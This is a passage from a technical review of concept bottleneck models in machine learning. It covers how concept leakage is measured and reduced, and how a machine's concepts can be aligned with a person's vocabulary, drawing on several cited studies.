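The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models got only about 3% of the bird attributes wrong.

Koh and colleagues also used the X-rays to test the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which learns its concepts without labels. They fitted linear functions to the network's activations to see how well they could recover the radiologists' concepts. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Training for interpretability in general had evidently not brought the network any closer to the concepts radiologists use.

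Labels also made the bird models more robust to changes in background. In one experiment, each species appeared against one type of background during training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes had appeared against many backgrounds during training and were less strongly correlated with any one of them than the species were.

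To simulate corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the annotators' labels. Replacing just two of the ten values reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, because its predictor had been trained on those labels. But a joint model with a low λ (0.01) got slightly worse when given the correct concepts, so its predictor must have relied on something in the predicted values other than what the annotators had marked.

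### Perfect labels and a hidden species

Concept leakage is information in a concept's value beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs in photographs where every animal has a tail. For the concept "has a tail", the model outputs 0.9 for every cat and 0.8 for every dog. With a threshold of 0.5, these values always match the annotators' labels, but they also distinguish cats from dogs.

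Having a tail carries no information about the species, because all the animals have one. The model's predicted value for that concept, however, carries the full bit of information about the species. A predictor that answers "cat" whenever the value is above 0.85 is always right, but its explanation for each cat would be that the animal has a tail.

Correcting the concept makes this model worse. Someone who sees a value of 0.8 for a dog with a clearly visible tail might raise it to 1, which changes the prediction to "cat". Doing this for every photograph would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

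A higher λ doesn't necessarily help. When a property is present, the usual concept loss is −ln of the concept's value, which averages 0.164 for values of 0.9 and 0.8. Values of 0.99 and 0.98 reduce the average to 0.015, but the value still determines the species, and the predictor only has to move its threshold to 0.985. The concept matches every label and still functions as a species detector, contrary to some researchers' claim that bottlenecks guarantee shared meaning by construction.

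### Leakage in trained models

In 2021 two groups showed that real models behave like this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck, and compared each one with a predictor given the radiologists' label for that concept. Depending on the concept, the predictors given labels had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single value could carry nearly as much information about the grade as ten.

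Margeloiu and colleagues found that independent and sequential training gave errors similar to those of the true labels, and suggested that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. But in their results, the sequential model did slightly better than the true label for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the tenth. This could be a small leak, or the network's continuous estimate of a concept such as joint narrowing could be finer than the radiologist's mark on a scale with a few steps.

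Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", so both labels were 0 for every remaining digit. They then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's values for the two concepts. The predictor was right 69% of the time, whereas the concept labels alone would allow only 50%.

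The encoder was never told whether a digit was odd or even, so training did not reward it for encoding this. The information leaked because the value of "is 4" depends on how far a digit lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and this distance varies with the digit's shape. The values tracked the main direction of variation in the images fairly closely (correlation −0.72), and that direction alone can distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time.

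Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had concept labels for the signs of the first two numbers only. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones have exactly one plus sign among the first two numbers, so a model given only those two signs can't tell them apart. A random pair of one positive and one negative case is therefore tied a quarter of the time, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75.

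Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled neuron to hold the missing information, but it did not consistently learn the third sign and sometimes contained information about the first two. Concept whitening did not stop leakage either. Its uncorrelated concepts can still depend on each other, and it summarises each concept by a single number while the predictor receives a more detailed representation.

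### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined two scores that compare a model's concept values with the annotators' labels. If ĉᵢ is the value of concept i and cᵢ its true label, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

This is the extra information the value carries about the final label, as a share of the label's entropy. In the example with the tails, I(ĉ;y) is 1 bit, I(c;y) is 0 and H(y) is 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum.

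Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concept values carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term allows for real relationships between concepts, so "has feathers" and "has a beak" may share as much information in the model as they do in the labels, but no more.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated images of shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second did 67 percentage points worse. The second model also had higher values on both leakage scores.

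Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. These correlations support the scores, but the benchmark is imperfect because, as Parisini and colleagues acknowledge, a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

They also found that leakage increased when λ was low, when the concept values could express more than the yes-or-no labels, when important concepts were missing, and when the predictor was too simple for the true relationship between concepts and label. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and raising it further made the models fail at the main task. To show why missing concepts matter, they describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right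 treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describe. If training puts this information into the value for the tumour's appearance, a doctor who corrects that value also unknowingly changes the model's information about the spread.

Scores for single concepts can miss information that is spread over several. Suppose that all the cats and dogs have tails and fur, and that the backgrounds are light or dark at random. "Has a tail" is 0.9 on light backgrounds and 0.8 on dark ones. "Has fur" is 0.9 for cats on light backgrounds and dogs on dark ones, and 0.8 for the rest. Neither value alone helps predict the species, so both concepts have a concepts-task leakage of 0. Together, however, the two values identify the species, because they match for every cat and differ for every dog.

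Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that covers all the concepts together:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

This measure of leakage is how much the concept values reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts. In the tails and fur example, it is 1 bit. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's concept values, then comparing their losses. They tested it mainly on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, and in nearly all settings the estimate fell when they reduced the leakage. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier. Both measures are statistical, whereas the paper introducing GlanceNets, another kind of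 concept-based model, defines leakage in causal terms.

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the example with the tails. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Continuous values gave high accuracy, and rounding them reduced it to about 50%. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with rounded values and independent training cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits.

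These positions are easier to reconcile if we consider the encoder and the predictor separately. Suppose the encoder misses the tails of 10% of dogs but never misses a cat's. A rounded value of 0 then always means "dog", and the concept carries about 0.05 bits of information about the species. A predictor trained on the encoder's output could learn this pattern, but one trained on the annotators' labels could not, because those labels don't contain the encoder's mistakes.

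### Restricting a concept to its own information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards the encoder for making each value zⱼ sufficient to predict its concept cⱼ, but doesn't penalise any other information in zⱼ. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

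They add a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that the value Zⱼ carries about the input X beyond the concept's label Cⱼ. In practice, the penalty for a yes-or-no concept is the squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target, which is 3 if the property is present and −3 if it is absent. All animals with tails therefore have the same target for the tail concept, whatever their species.

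Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. Without this noise, a predictor could exploit even a tiny difference between values. If the average for cats were 0.1 higher than the average for dogs, a noiseless value would reveal the species every time, but a noisy one would carry only about 0.002 bits of information about the species.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept sets. They then measured how much the concept values reduced a classifier's uncertainty about these properties when the classifier already had the true concepts. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with their method at its strictest setting. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image collections with known generative factors, and AwA2 is a collection of animal photographs.

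| Dataset | Leaked information, ordinary | Leaked information, strict | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy on the birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%, so the penalty mostly removed information that did not belong to the concepts. It removed little on CIFAR10, and the researchers acknowledge that varied images remain difficult. With weaker penalties, the models also benefited more from corrections than the alternatives did. By contrast, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its error.

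The collapse in accuracy on the first two datasets is arguably a success, because the concepts there contained little information about the label and the ordinary models' near-perfect scores depended on leaked information. But the measurements can understate a leak. At the weakest setting on Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape, measured leakage was 2.5% and accuracy was still 100%. The leakage figure measured information about the colours of the floor and walls, but the concept values must still have contained enough information to identify the shape.

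### The case for some leakage

Almudévar and colleagues accept lower accuracy as necessary for a faithful explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers the loss of accuracy too great, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If the concept set omits scales, a model without leakage will have trouble recognising reptiles, and few people would use it.

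Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which assume that each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction changes and a residual part. First, the residual parts R together must contain nearly all the information about the label Y that the input X adds to the true concepts C, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Second, the correctable part of each concept must contribute about as much information about the label as the true concept would. The model of cats and dogs fails because one number represents both the tail and the species. With a separate number for the species, a user could correct the tail without changing the species.

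To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for mistakes in the final label after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones. In a test on the birds with only 22 concepts, a leaky model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky one responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models. This overlap was 4.5 between two training runs of the model without leakage, and only 2.0 for a leaky model trained without the new loss.

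Espinosa Zarlenga argues from these results that the usual complaint about leakage is unfalsifiable, because nobody has defined interpretability in a way that makes the leaky model worse. The separate neurons do improve grounding, because a named concept no longer has to carry unrelated information. But the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from the 500 unlabelled neurons, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much those neurons contribute in total. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that in leaky models the most important concepts may contribute much less than all the others combined. In that case, a user who reads only the top five would see correct names, but only for a small part of the decision.

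### Whose labels?

All of these measures treat the human-made concept labels as the truth. Most of the X-ray labels that Koh and colleagues used for corrections came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings".

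The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network can therefore predict leg colour by recognising the species from the bird's head, even if the legs are hidden. This may help explain another result from Margeloiu and colleagues, who mapped the pixels that influenced each concept. In their examples, "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the legs, though they caution that such maps may be unreliable for this purpose. If a label contains information about the species, a leakage score that compares the model with the label will count that information as part of the concept.

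Expert labels are also expensive, and most datasets have none. Many researchers now label concepts with a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text. Some compute how similar an image is to a phrase such as "has a red beak", while others use a detector to find the described object. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such systems with expert annotations on three datasets. They gave every system the experts' list of concepts so that differences in vocabulary would not affect the comparison.

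They assessed four aspects of quality: agreement with the expert labels, leakage, disentanglement, and correlations absent from the true concepts. Their leakage score compares how well a simple classifier can predict the final label from the model's concept values and from the experts' concept labels. The comparison starts with the concepts least correlated with the final label according to the experts, then adds the others one by one in order of increasing correlation. The score averages any advantage of the model's values over the experts' labels. An advantage early in this sequence suggests leakage, because those concepts should be of little use for predicting the final label.

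Debole and colleagues found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from expert labels, even when experts wrote the descriptions. They also report that concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated, and that models often predicted the final label correctly from poor concepts. For example, a model might correctly sort celebrities into men and women using a "necktie" concept that is active even for men without neckties. Closer agreement with expert labels would fix this mistake, but the weak correlation suggests it wouldn't reliably fix leakage or entanglement.

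De Santis and colleagues reverse the order and let the network's own concepts determine the vocabulary. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished image classifier and discard entries that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. Merge entries whose names mean nearly the same thing.
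3. Ask GPT-4.1 to mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images per concept.
4. Train a new concept layer on these marks, and a classifier that predicts the label from a few of the concepts.

In the third step, De Santis and colleagues turn the names into labels that the new concept layer has to match. Attaching the names directly to the autoencoder's entries would be simpler, but they decided against it because a name is "only a hypothesis" about what an entry does, and such hypotheses are hard to verify. They report that their model is more accurate than earlier bottleneck models that use equally few concepts per decision.

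Relabelling makes the name fit better but changes the concept. If an entry responds to curved beaks and GPT-4.1 names it "long beak", the new layer will learn something closer to long beaks, which the original classifier may never have used. The labels may not follow the name strictly either. GPT-4.1 is also given the 25 images that activate the entry most strongly while it labels the others, so it could mark an image as "long beak" because the image resembles those examples. Since GPT-4.1 both chooses the names and applies them, each concept's meaning depends on which images it marked, and a reader may understand the same words differently.

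## Matching the machine's concepts to one person's vocabulary

The annotator who labels a concept is rarely the person who reads the explanation. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) therefore define interpretability relative to a particular reader. For example, they note that an explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which a patient would not understand. They consider a machine's concepts interpretable to a given person if that person's names for their own concepts keep their meaning when applied to the machine's. "Alignment" is their term for a correspondence between the two sets of concepts that allows this.

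### Turning one knob at a time

A person and a machine receive the same input, produced by a set of generative factors. The person describes it with their own concepts, H, and the machine encodes it in its concepts, M. The person's concepts don't have to match the generative factors. For example, a colour-blind person can't distinguish some wavelengths that affect a picture, and most people can see that an apple is red without understanding the biology of ripening.

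Marconato and colleagues describe naming the machine's variables after a person's concepts as a kind of game. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns one knob, which changes only that concept in the input, and watches the display. If they can work out which variable responds, they give that variable the knob's name. In practice nobody has such knobs, so researchers collect or construct labelled inputs and look for matches between the labels and the machine's variables.

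The game works if every machine concept has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Hᵢ is one of the person's concepts and Nⱼ is independent noise. This formula comes with two conditions:

1. **No mixing.** As long as Hᵢ stays fixed, Mⱼ doesn't respond to changes in anything else, apart from the noise.
2. **Monotonicity.** As Hᵢ increases, the average of Mⱼ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

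Each of the person's concepts must also match at least one machine concept. It may match several, so alignment allows the redundancy that the diversity requirement is meant to prevent.

Suppose the inputs come from sensors pointed at a mug, and the person's concepts are the mug's temperature in degrees Celsius and its color (red or white). The table shows three possible machine concepts.

| Machine concept | White mug at 10, 20 and 30 °C | Red mug at 10, 20 and 30 °C | Result |
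|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit | 50, 68, 86 | 50, 68, 86 | Meets both conditions |
| Scrambled scale | 30, 10, 20 | 30, 10, 20 | Fails monotonicity |
| Temperature, plus 10 if red | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | Fails no mixing |

Someone who turns the temperature knob will soon recognise the Fahrenheit reading as temperature. They can also tell that the scrambled reading depends on temperature, but not what a higher value means. The mixed reading is ambiguous because a value of 20 could mean a white mug at 20 degrees or a red one at 10.

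Monotonicity is an imperfect test of whether a person could follow the display. It depends only on the average reading, so a thermometer whose average reading rises by a thousandth of a degree per real degree would pass, even if noise of 50 degrees hid the change. A noiseless thermometer that rounds to whole degrees would confuse few people, but it would fail because it gives the same reading at 20.1 and 20.2 degrees.

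The definition distinguishes the two descriptions of the four coloured shapes, which fidelity and diversity could not do. For someone whose concepts are shape (S) and colour (C), representation A passes, but representation B fails because turning either knob changes S xor C. For the card player who treats blue squares and red circles as a suit, B passes and A fails.

### Why disentanglement is weaker

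Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement. To measure violations, they use a score from earlier research. They fix one factor, then measure how much a machine concept's behaviour changes when they also force the other factors to particular values. The score takes the largest change over the forced values and averages it over the values of the fixed factor.

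Suppose the mug is red half the time and its temperature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 degrees. With the temperature fixed at 20, the mixed reading averages 25. Forcing the mug to be white lowers it to 20, and forcing it to be red raises it to 30, a change of 5 either way. With the colour fixed instead, forcing the temperature can move the reading up to 50 from its average. The mixed reading's score is the smaller figure, 5, because a concept needs only one factor that, once fixed, keeps the others from affecting it. A perfect score is 0, which the scrambled scale gets because fixing the temperature completely determines its reading.

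Disentanglement therefore permits any scrambling of a concept's values, as long as no other factor is involved. It even permits a reading that gives only the distance from 50 degrees, which is the same for 40 and 60. Monotonicity excludes both cases, but it is a conservative requirement. It excludes "distance from 50 degrees" even though that is easy to understand, and it would allow a very hard-to-read scale that rises by 1 between 0 and 90 degrees and by a million after that. Marconato and colleagues allow stricter versions for particular applications.

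### Blocks of concepts

Some mixtures are harmless. Suppose a person thinks of a disc's position as horizontal and vertical coordinates, while the machine uses distance and direction from the centre. A disc at (3, 4) is at distance 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it one unit to the right changes the distance to about 5.7 and the angle to 45 degrees. Changing one of the person's coordinates has changed both machine variables, so the machine fails the no-mixing condition even though polar coordinates are a good way to describe a position.

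Marconato and colleagues therefore define a version in which the person matches blocks of concepts. Variables may mix within a block but not between blocks. The horizontal and vertical coordinates form one block, which matches the block of distance and direction. Since monotonicity no longer makes sense for several variables at once, they instead require the average relationship between matching blocks to be invertible and "simulatable", meaning that the person can anticipate how the machine's block will change. They expect a block containing nose shape and sky colour to fail because its contents are not "semantically compatible". A complicated distortion of the plane may also fail, even if it is invertible.

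If shape and colour form one block, representation B of the coloured shapes meets every formal condition, because (S xor C, C) is an invertible function of (S, C). Whether B is aligned then depends entirely on simulatability, that is, on whether the person can anticipate S xor C, which depends on how much practice they have had. Marconato and colleagues' preprint, posted two months before the journal version, suggests assessing simulatability through user studies. The journal version omits that suggestion, but both versions state that simulatability depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and that a single accepted definition is hard to give.

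### Concepts that cause one another

The temperature and colour of a painted mug can change independently, but heating a metal bar changes its colour. Someone who knows this would not accept a machine variable as "temperature" unless changing the temperature affected the machine's "colour" in a similar way. Suppose the machine stores the bar's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and its colour in a third variable. Heating the bar should change all three variables, while painting it should change only the third. Marconato and colleagues show that block alignment ensures this behaviour, because the machine's variables follow the changes in the bar.

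Matching the machine's concepts to a person's vocabulary doesn't ensure that a change made inside the machine has the right consequences. If a user raises the machine's temperature value directly, the colour value stays the same unless the machine has its own causal link between the two. People correct bottleneck models this way, and an ordinary bottleneck model has no such links. A user who asks what the model would predict for a hotter bar therefore gets the prediction for a hot bar with the colour of a cold one.

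To exclude this, Marconato and colleagues require the machine's causal model to be an aligned causal abstraction of the person's. This means that two ways of predicting an intervention's effect must agree for every possible intervention. If the intervention is heating the bar, we can work out the consequences in the person's causal model and translate the result into machine variables, or we can translate the heating into a change in the machine's variables and work out the consequences in the machine's causal model.

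### Leakage and its bounds

In this framework, concept leakage is a form of mixing. In the example of the cats and dogs with tails, replacing a cat with a dog can change the value of "has a tail" even when the tail stays the same. Marconato and colleagues argue that such leaks occur because the concept hasn't been separated from other factors, not because yes-or-no concepts are given continuous values, as other researchers have claimed.

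Their definition starts with a label that the concepts should not be able to predict. Suppose M is supposed to describe the shape and size of a white figure, or sprite, on a black background, while the label Y depends only on the sprite's position P. An experimenter sets the position independently of shape and size, so M can help predict Y only if it contains information about position. The leakage Λ is the average log-likelihood of the correct label under the best predictor that uses M, minus the same quantity for the best predictor that doesn't. They prove that

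I(M;Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(P;Y)

The upper bound means the concepts can't leak more about the label than the position reveals. The lower bound means all the information M contains about the label counts as leakage. For example, if both values of a yes-or-no label are equally common and a predictor gets 90% of cases right from M alone, M must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label, so the leakage is between 0.53 bits and 1 bit.

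They also prove that aligned concepts have zero leakage. But their next claim, that zero leakage is possible only if M contains no information about P, doesn't follow. They use the data-processing inequality to derive I(M;Y) ≥ I(M;P), but it gives the reverse, I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;P). Processing a variable can't add information about another one, and the label Y is computed from the position P, so M can't contain more information about Y than about P.

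Suppose a sprite is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, the label is whether it is on the left or the right, and M encodes whether it is at the top or the bottom. M doesn't help predict the label, so the leakage is 0, but M contains one bit of information about position.

The mistake appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It affects how to interpret a test, but not the bounds or the proof that aligned concepts don't leak. Finding no leakage for one label doesn't show that a concept is free of outside information. A concept is free of it only if the leakage is zero for every label that depends on position, including one that gives the position itself.

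### GlanceNets

An earlier paper, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), introduced a simpler form of alignment. It assumed that the user already understood some of the generative factors, so these could stand in for the user's concepts. A GlanceNet is a concept-based variational autoencoder with two groups of variables. Training matches the first group to human labels for the chosen factors, and a linear classifier predicts the label from this group. The second group helps only to reconstruct the input, so it can hold details for which the user has no concept.

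A GlanceNet also rejects inputs that look unfamiliar. During training it learns a prototype for each class, which is the class's typical position in the space of the model's variables. It then rejects any input that is too far from every prototype or that it reconstructs too poorly. The researchers set these thresholds to accept about 95% of the training examples.

To test for leakage, they trained models on sprites that varied in shape, size and rotation but stayed near the centre of the image. They then moved the sprites around and checked whether a classifier could use the concept values for shape, size and rotation to predict a label that depended only on position. They also repeated the experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, in which the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" help to tell whether other digits are odd or even. They measured leakage on the digits as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0%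 for random guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Leakage, sprites | Leakage, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 80% | about 28% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 98% | about 30% |
| GlanceNet | negligible | about 2% |

The whole improvement in leakage comes from rejecting inputs. The full GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test digits and almost all the test sprites, and the researchers counted each rejection as a random guess. By this measure, a model that rejected everything would have no leakage. GlanceNet's concept values leaked at least as much as the bottleneck model's.

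This is consistent with the later theorem that aligned concepts don't leak. The models were trained only on centred sprites, and a concept can be aligned on those and still respond to position when a sprite moves to a corner. An alignment score therefore applies only to inputs like the ones used to compute it. Rejection is still useful to a user, because having no explanation is better than having one based on concepts that have lost their meaning.

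### Measuring alignment

Marconato and colleagues used an existing score, linear DCI, to measure alignment in GlanceNets. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the generative factors from the machine's concepts, then checked how each concept's weights were distributed. The score is highest when each concept helps predict only one factor, and it falls as the weights spread over several.

The researchers compared GlanceNets with bottleneck models on two collections of artificial images and one of celebrity photographs, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training examples. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. On the artificial images, both kinds of model were well aligned even when only 1% of the examples had labels. On the photographs, GlanceNets had an advantage of almost 8% when all the examples had labels, but both kinds did poorly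 with 1%. The test on photographs used only ten of the 40 annotated attributes, which the researchers chose because bottleneck models could learn them well.

A high linear DCI together with an accurate regression is good evidence of alignment, but a low score is not good evidence against it. For example, a machine concept equal to the exponential of temperature meets both conditions for alignment, yet a linear regression predicts temperature from it poorly.

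The score can also identify the wrong concept as mixed. Suppose one machine concept is the mixed reading from the mug, temperature plus 10 if red, and another is "red". The regression recovers the temperature by subtracting 10 times the second concept from the first, and it recovers the colour from the second alone. The mixed concept looks pure because it helps predict only temperature, while "red" looks mixed because it helps predict both factors. The overall score correctly shows that something is wrong, but anyone who used the individual weights to assign names would call the mixed reading "temperature".

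In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. For monotonicity, they suggest turning a knob between many pairs of values and checking whether larger changes in the person's concept go with larger changes in the machine's. But this measure also penalises some monotonic scales. If the machine stores the square of the temperature, going from 0 to 10 degrees changes the stored value by 100, while the smaller step from 90 to 95 changes it by 925. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that no existing measure suits concepts that form blocks or cause one another.

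Later work measures other kinds of correspondence. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) argues for looking beyond individual concepts, and compares the relationships between a model's concepts with formal human knowledge, which is a shared standard rather than one person's vocabulary. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes being able to translate one representation into another from having consistent concepts, and reports that neither reliably produces the other. It also distinguishes matching on individual inputs from matching in overall distribution, and reports that on real data two sets of concepts can match in distribution without matching on individual inputs. In a controlled study, its alignment score agreed with people's perception of whether concepts were aligned. The GlanceNets experiments did not check linear DCI in this way.

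### What the person has to supply

The definition takes the person's concepts as given. Marconato and colleagues describe H as "understandable, by definition" to the person it belongs to. This is reasonable, since people presumably understand their own concepts, but alignment then passes grounding from the person's concepts to the machine's without explaining where it comes from. The mathematics also requires H to be a list of variables with definite values. A person can easily give a value for temperature, but would find it much harder to give one for "sporty", one of the properties in the paper's example of a red sports car.

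Marconato and colleagues define alignment for generative factors that the person understands, then say that the definition works equally well for H, the person's own concepts. But in their causal diagram, the input causes both H and the machine's concepts. Strictly speaking, an intervention on H would change what the person perceives without changing the input or the machine's variables. The intervention has to change the input instead, and many different inputs can produce the same H. Suppose a colour-blind person can't tell red mugs from green ones, and a machine concept mixes temperature with that colour difference. If colour varies independently of everything the person perceives, the definition could treat it as noise and count the concept as aligned, so the guarantee against leakage would not cover colour.

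Someone also has to collect labels from the reader. Marconato and colleagues consider crowd workers impractical for specialised fields such as medicine, and warn that concepts taken from online sources or language models may be incomplete or mix several meanings. They suggest training on generic labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the reader, or asking the reader only about the concepts that seem least aligned, but they leave open how to estimate alignment without a full set of labels.

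The number of labeled examples needed depends on how well the machine's concepts already align with the person's. Suppose a person has ten independent yes-or-no concepts, which can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the machine encodes each combination in an arbitrary way, matching the two vocabularies may require an example of every combination. If each of the machine's variables already corresponds to one concept, changing each variable once is enough, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of concepts.

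Without such labels, a translation can preserve every prediction and still reverse the meanings. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) illustrates this with the English and Latin words for zero and one, which a formally sound translation can swap. Exclusive or, for example, gives the same output when both of its inputs are inverted. The proposed solution is to test which concepts match most closely and relabel them accordingly. The monotonicity condition would not rule out the swap, because it allows a machine's scale to run backwards, but turning the knob once would show the person which way the scale runs.

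Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment is enough for understanding, since a reader may still misinterpret an explanation because of inattention, confusion or too much information. They leave the design of better presentations to others. An aligned explanation can also be unfaithful. For concepts extracted from a finished network, alignment is about how they relate to the person's concepts, while faithfulness is about how they relate to the network's internal representation.

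They also don't consider perfect alignment necessary. People often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so an approximate match may be enough. The match also only needs to cover the concepts and values that appear in explanations. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a reliable concept of red, but how its colour concept treats blue doesn't matter much.

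## Defining a concept by its names and the objects they cover

Marconato and colleagues test whether a person's name for a concept can also be used for a machine's concept by changing one thing and watching how both concepts respond. Another way to compare two vocabularies is to check whether their words apply to the same objects. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include this comparison in their definition of an interpretable model in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They argue that earlier definitions give no formal way to test whether a model is interpretable or to design one that is.

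Their definition has four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation, such as translating the model's variables into the user's words. The paper states them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that reasons with diagrams of arrows. Each diagram below has two routes, and the condition holds if both lead to the same result.

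### Predicting the model and compressing its input

Inference equivariance requires that the user can predict what the model will do. We can run the model and translate its output into the user's terms, or translate the input and let the user work out the output:

```
input → model's output → output in the user's terms
input → input in the user's terms → output the user predicts
```

Barbiero and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because checking every input takes too long, the translation may be wrong, and correct predictions don't show that the user understands how the model works. Even black-and-white pictures of 10 × 10 pixels would require 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰. That is too many to carry out, although Barbiero and colleagues are wrong to say it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at 10⁸⁰. Each of the remaining conditions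 addresses one of the three problems.

Information invariance makes the checking shorter. It requires a small set of variables Z from which the output can be predicted as well as from the whole input:

```
input → output
input → Z → output
```

Z must keep all the information the input X carries about the model's output Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), but have much less entropy than X. Keeping this information is task fidelity, with the model's output in place of the label. Instance fidelity is undesirable here because details that don't affect the output only make checking take longer.

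Diversity has no condition of its own. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one way of achieving information invariance, but low entropy doesn't ensure that concepts are few and non-overlapping. Duplicates of "striped" add no entropy, so Z could contain a hundred of them. Z could also be just the prediction, like "is a zebra" in a zebra detector. The paper excludes trivial models whose output depends on only one input variable, and Z would need a similar rule.

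### When words and objects fix each other

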